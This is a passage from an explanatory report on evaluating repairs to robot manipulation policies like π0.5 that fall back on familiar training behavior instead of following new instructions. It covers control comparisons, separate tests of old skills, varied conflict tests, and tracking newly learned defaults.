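Scenes that force a different choice therefore seem useful, and perhaps necessary, but they are not enough if the agent lacks the skill to act on that choice. A developer with a fixed budget should first count how many different actions each instruction requires in the training data. If an instruction always requires the same action, the next demonstration should probably come from a new layout.

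### Checks on an apparent repair

The policies compared before and after a repair should differ only in that repair. In Chen and colleagues' tests with exchanged objects in the Object suite, the official π0.5 succeeded in 18.2% of episodes and the policy with paired training in 70.8%. But a control policy trained with the same recipe but without the new scenes scored 38.3%, so about 20 of the 53 points came from the recipe. On changed Spatial tasks, the official policy scored 53.0%, the control 22.3% and the paired policy 22.1%, so comparing the paired policy only with the official one would wrongly attribute a 31-point loss to the new scenes.

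Skill on old tasks needs a separate test. Among the early Object experiments, using every kind of mirroring gave the best score with exchanged objects, 12%, but lowered ordinary success to 29%. Chen and colleagues rejected that version, though a developer who looked only at the score with exchanged objects would have chosen it.

The test conflicts should also differ from those in the new training data. One of the four training layouts for the real arm matched the arrangement in the exchanged-objects test, so Chen and colleagues trained separate policies without that layout for this test. The paired version succeeded in 20 of 20 trials, compared with 4 of 20 for the ordinary policy. Tests should also cover several kinds of conflict, because a method can improve results on one kind and worsen them on another. Zhang and colleagues found that APT, the training method from Xu and colleagues, reached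 the requested object more often than π0.5 after a new request (50.1% versus 44.6%) but less often after the target had moved (54.9% versus 62.6%).

Finally, the developer has to measure again how often the agent falls back on familiar behavior. Chen and colleagues came close to this by repeating their 381 episodes with altered instructions or scenes. The share in which the robot did, or nearly did, what was required rose from 27% to 48%, familiar behavior fell from 69% to 47%, and incoherent movement rose only from 4% to 5%. A repair should produce this pattern, although the policies also differed in their training recipe. On the Goal suite, however, familiar behavior fell by about 22 points while incoherent movement rose by 7.5, so roughly a third of the fall did not turn into goal following.

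Those labels counted a return to any training task. A developer who tracks only the old default could miss a new one. Suppose a robot used to put the bowl on the plate regardless of its instructions, and its developer adds many demonstrations of putting the cup there. When told to put the spoon on the plate, the robot now moves the cup. Its rate of moving the bowl has dropped to zero, but it still ignores the instruction. Running the retrained robot without an instruction could reveal the new habit. The tester then needs new tests whose instructions conflict with moving the cup, and can no longer use "put the cup on the plate" as a held-out goal because it is now in the training data.
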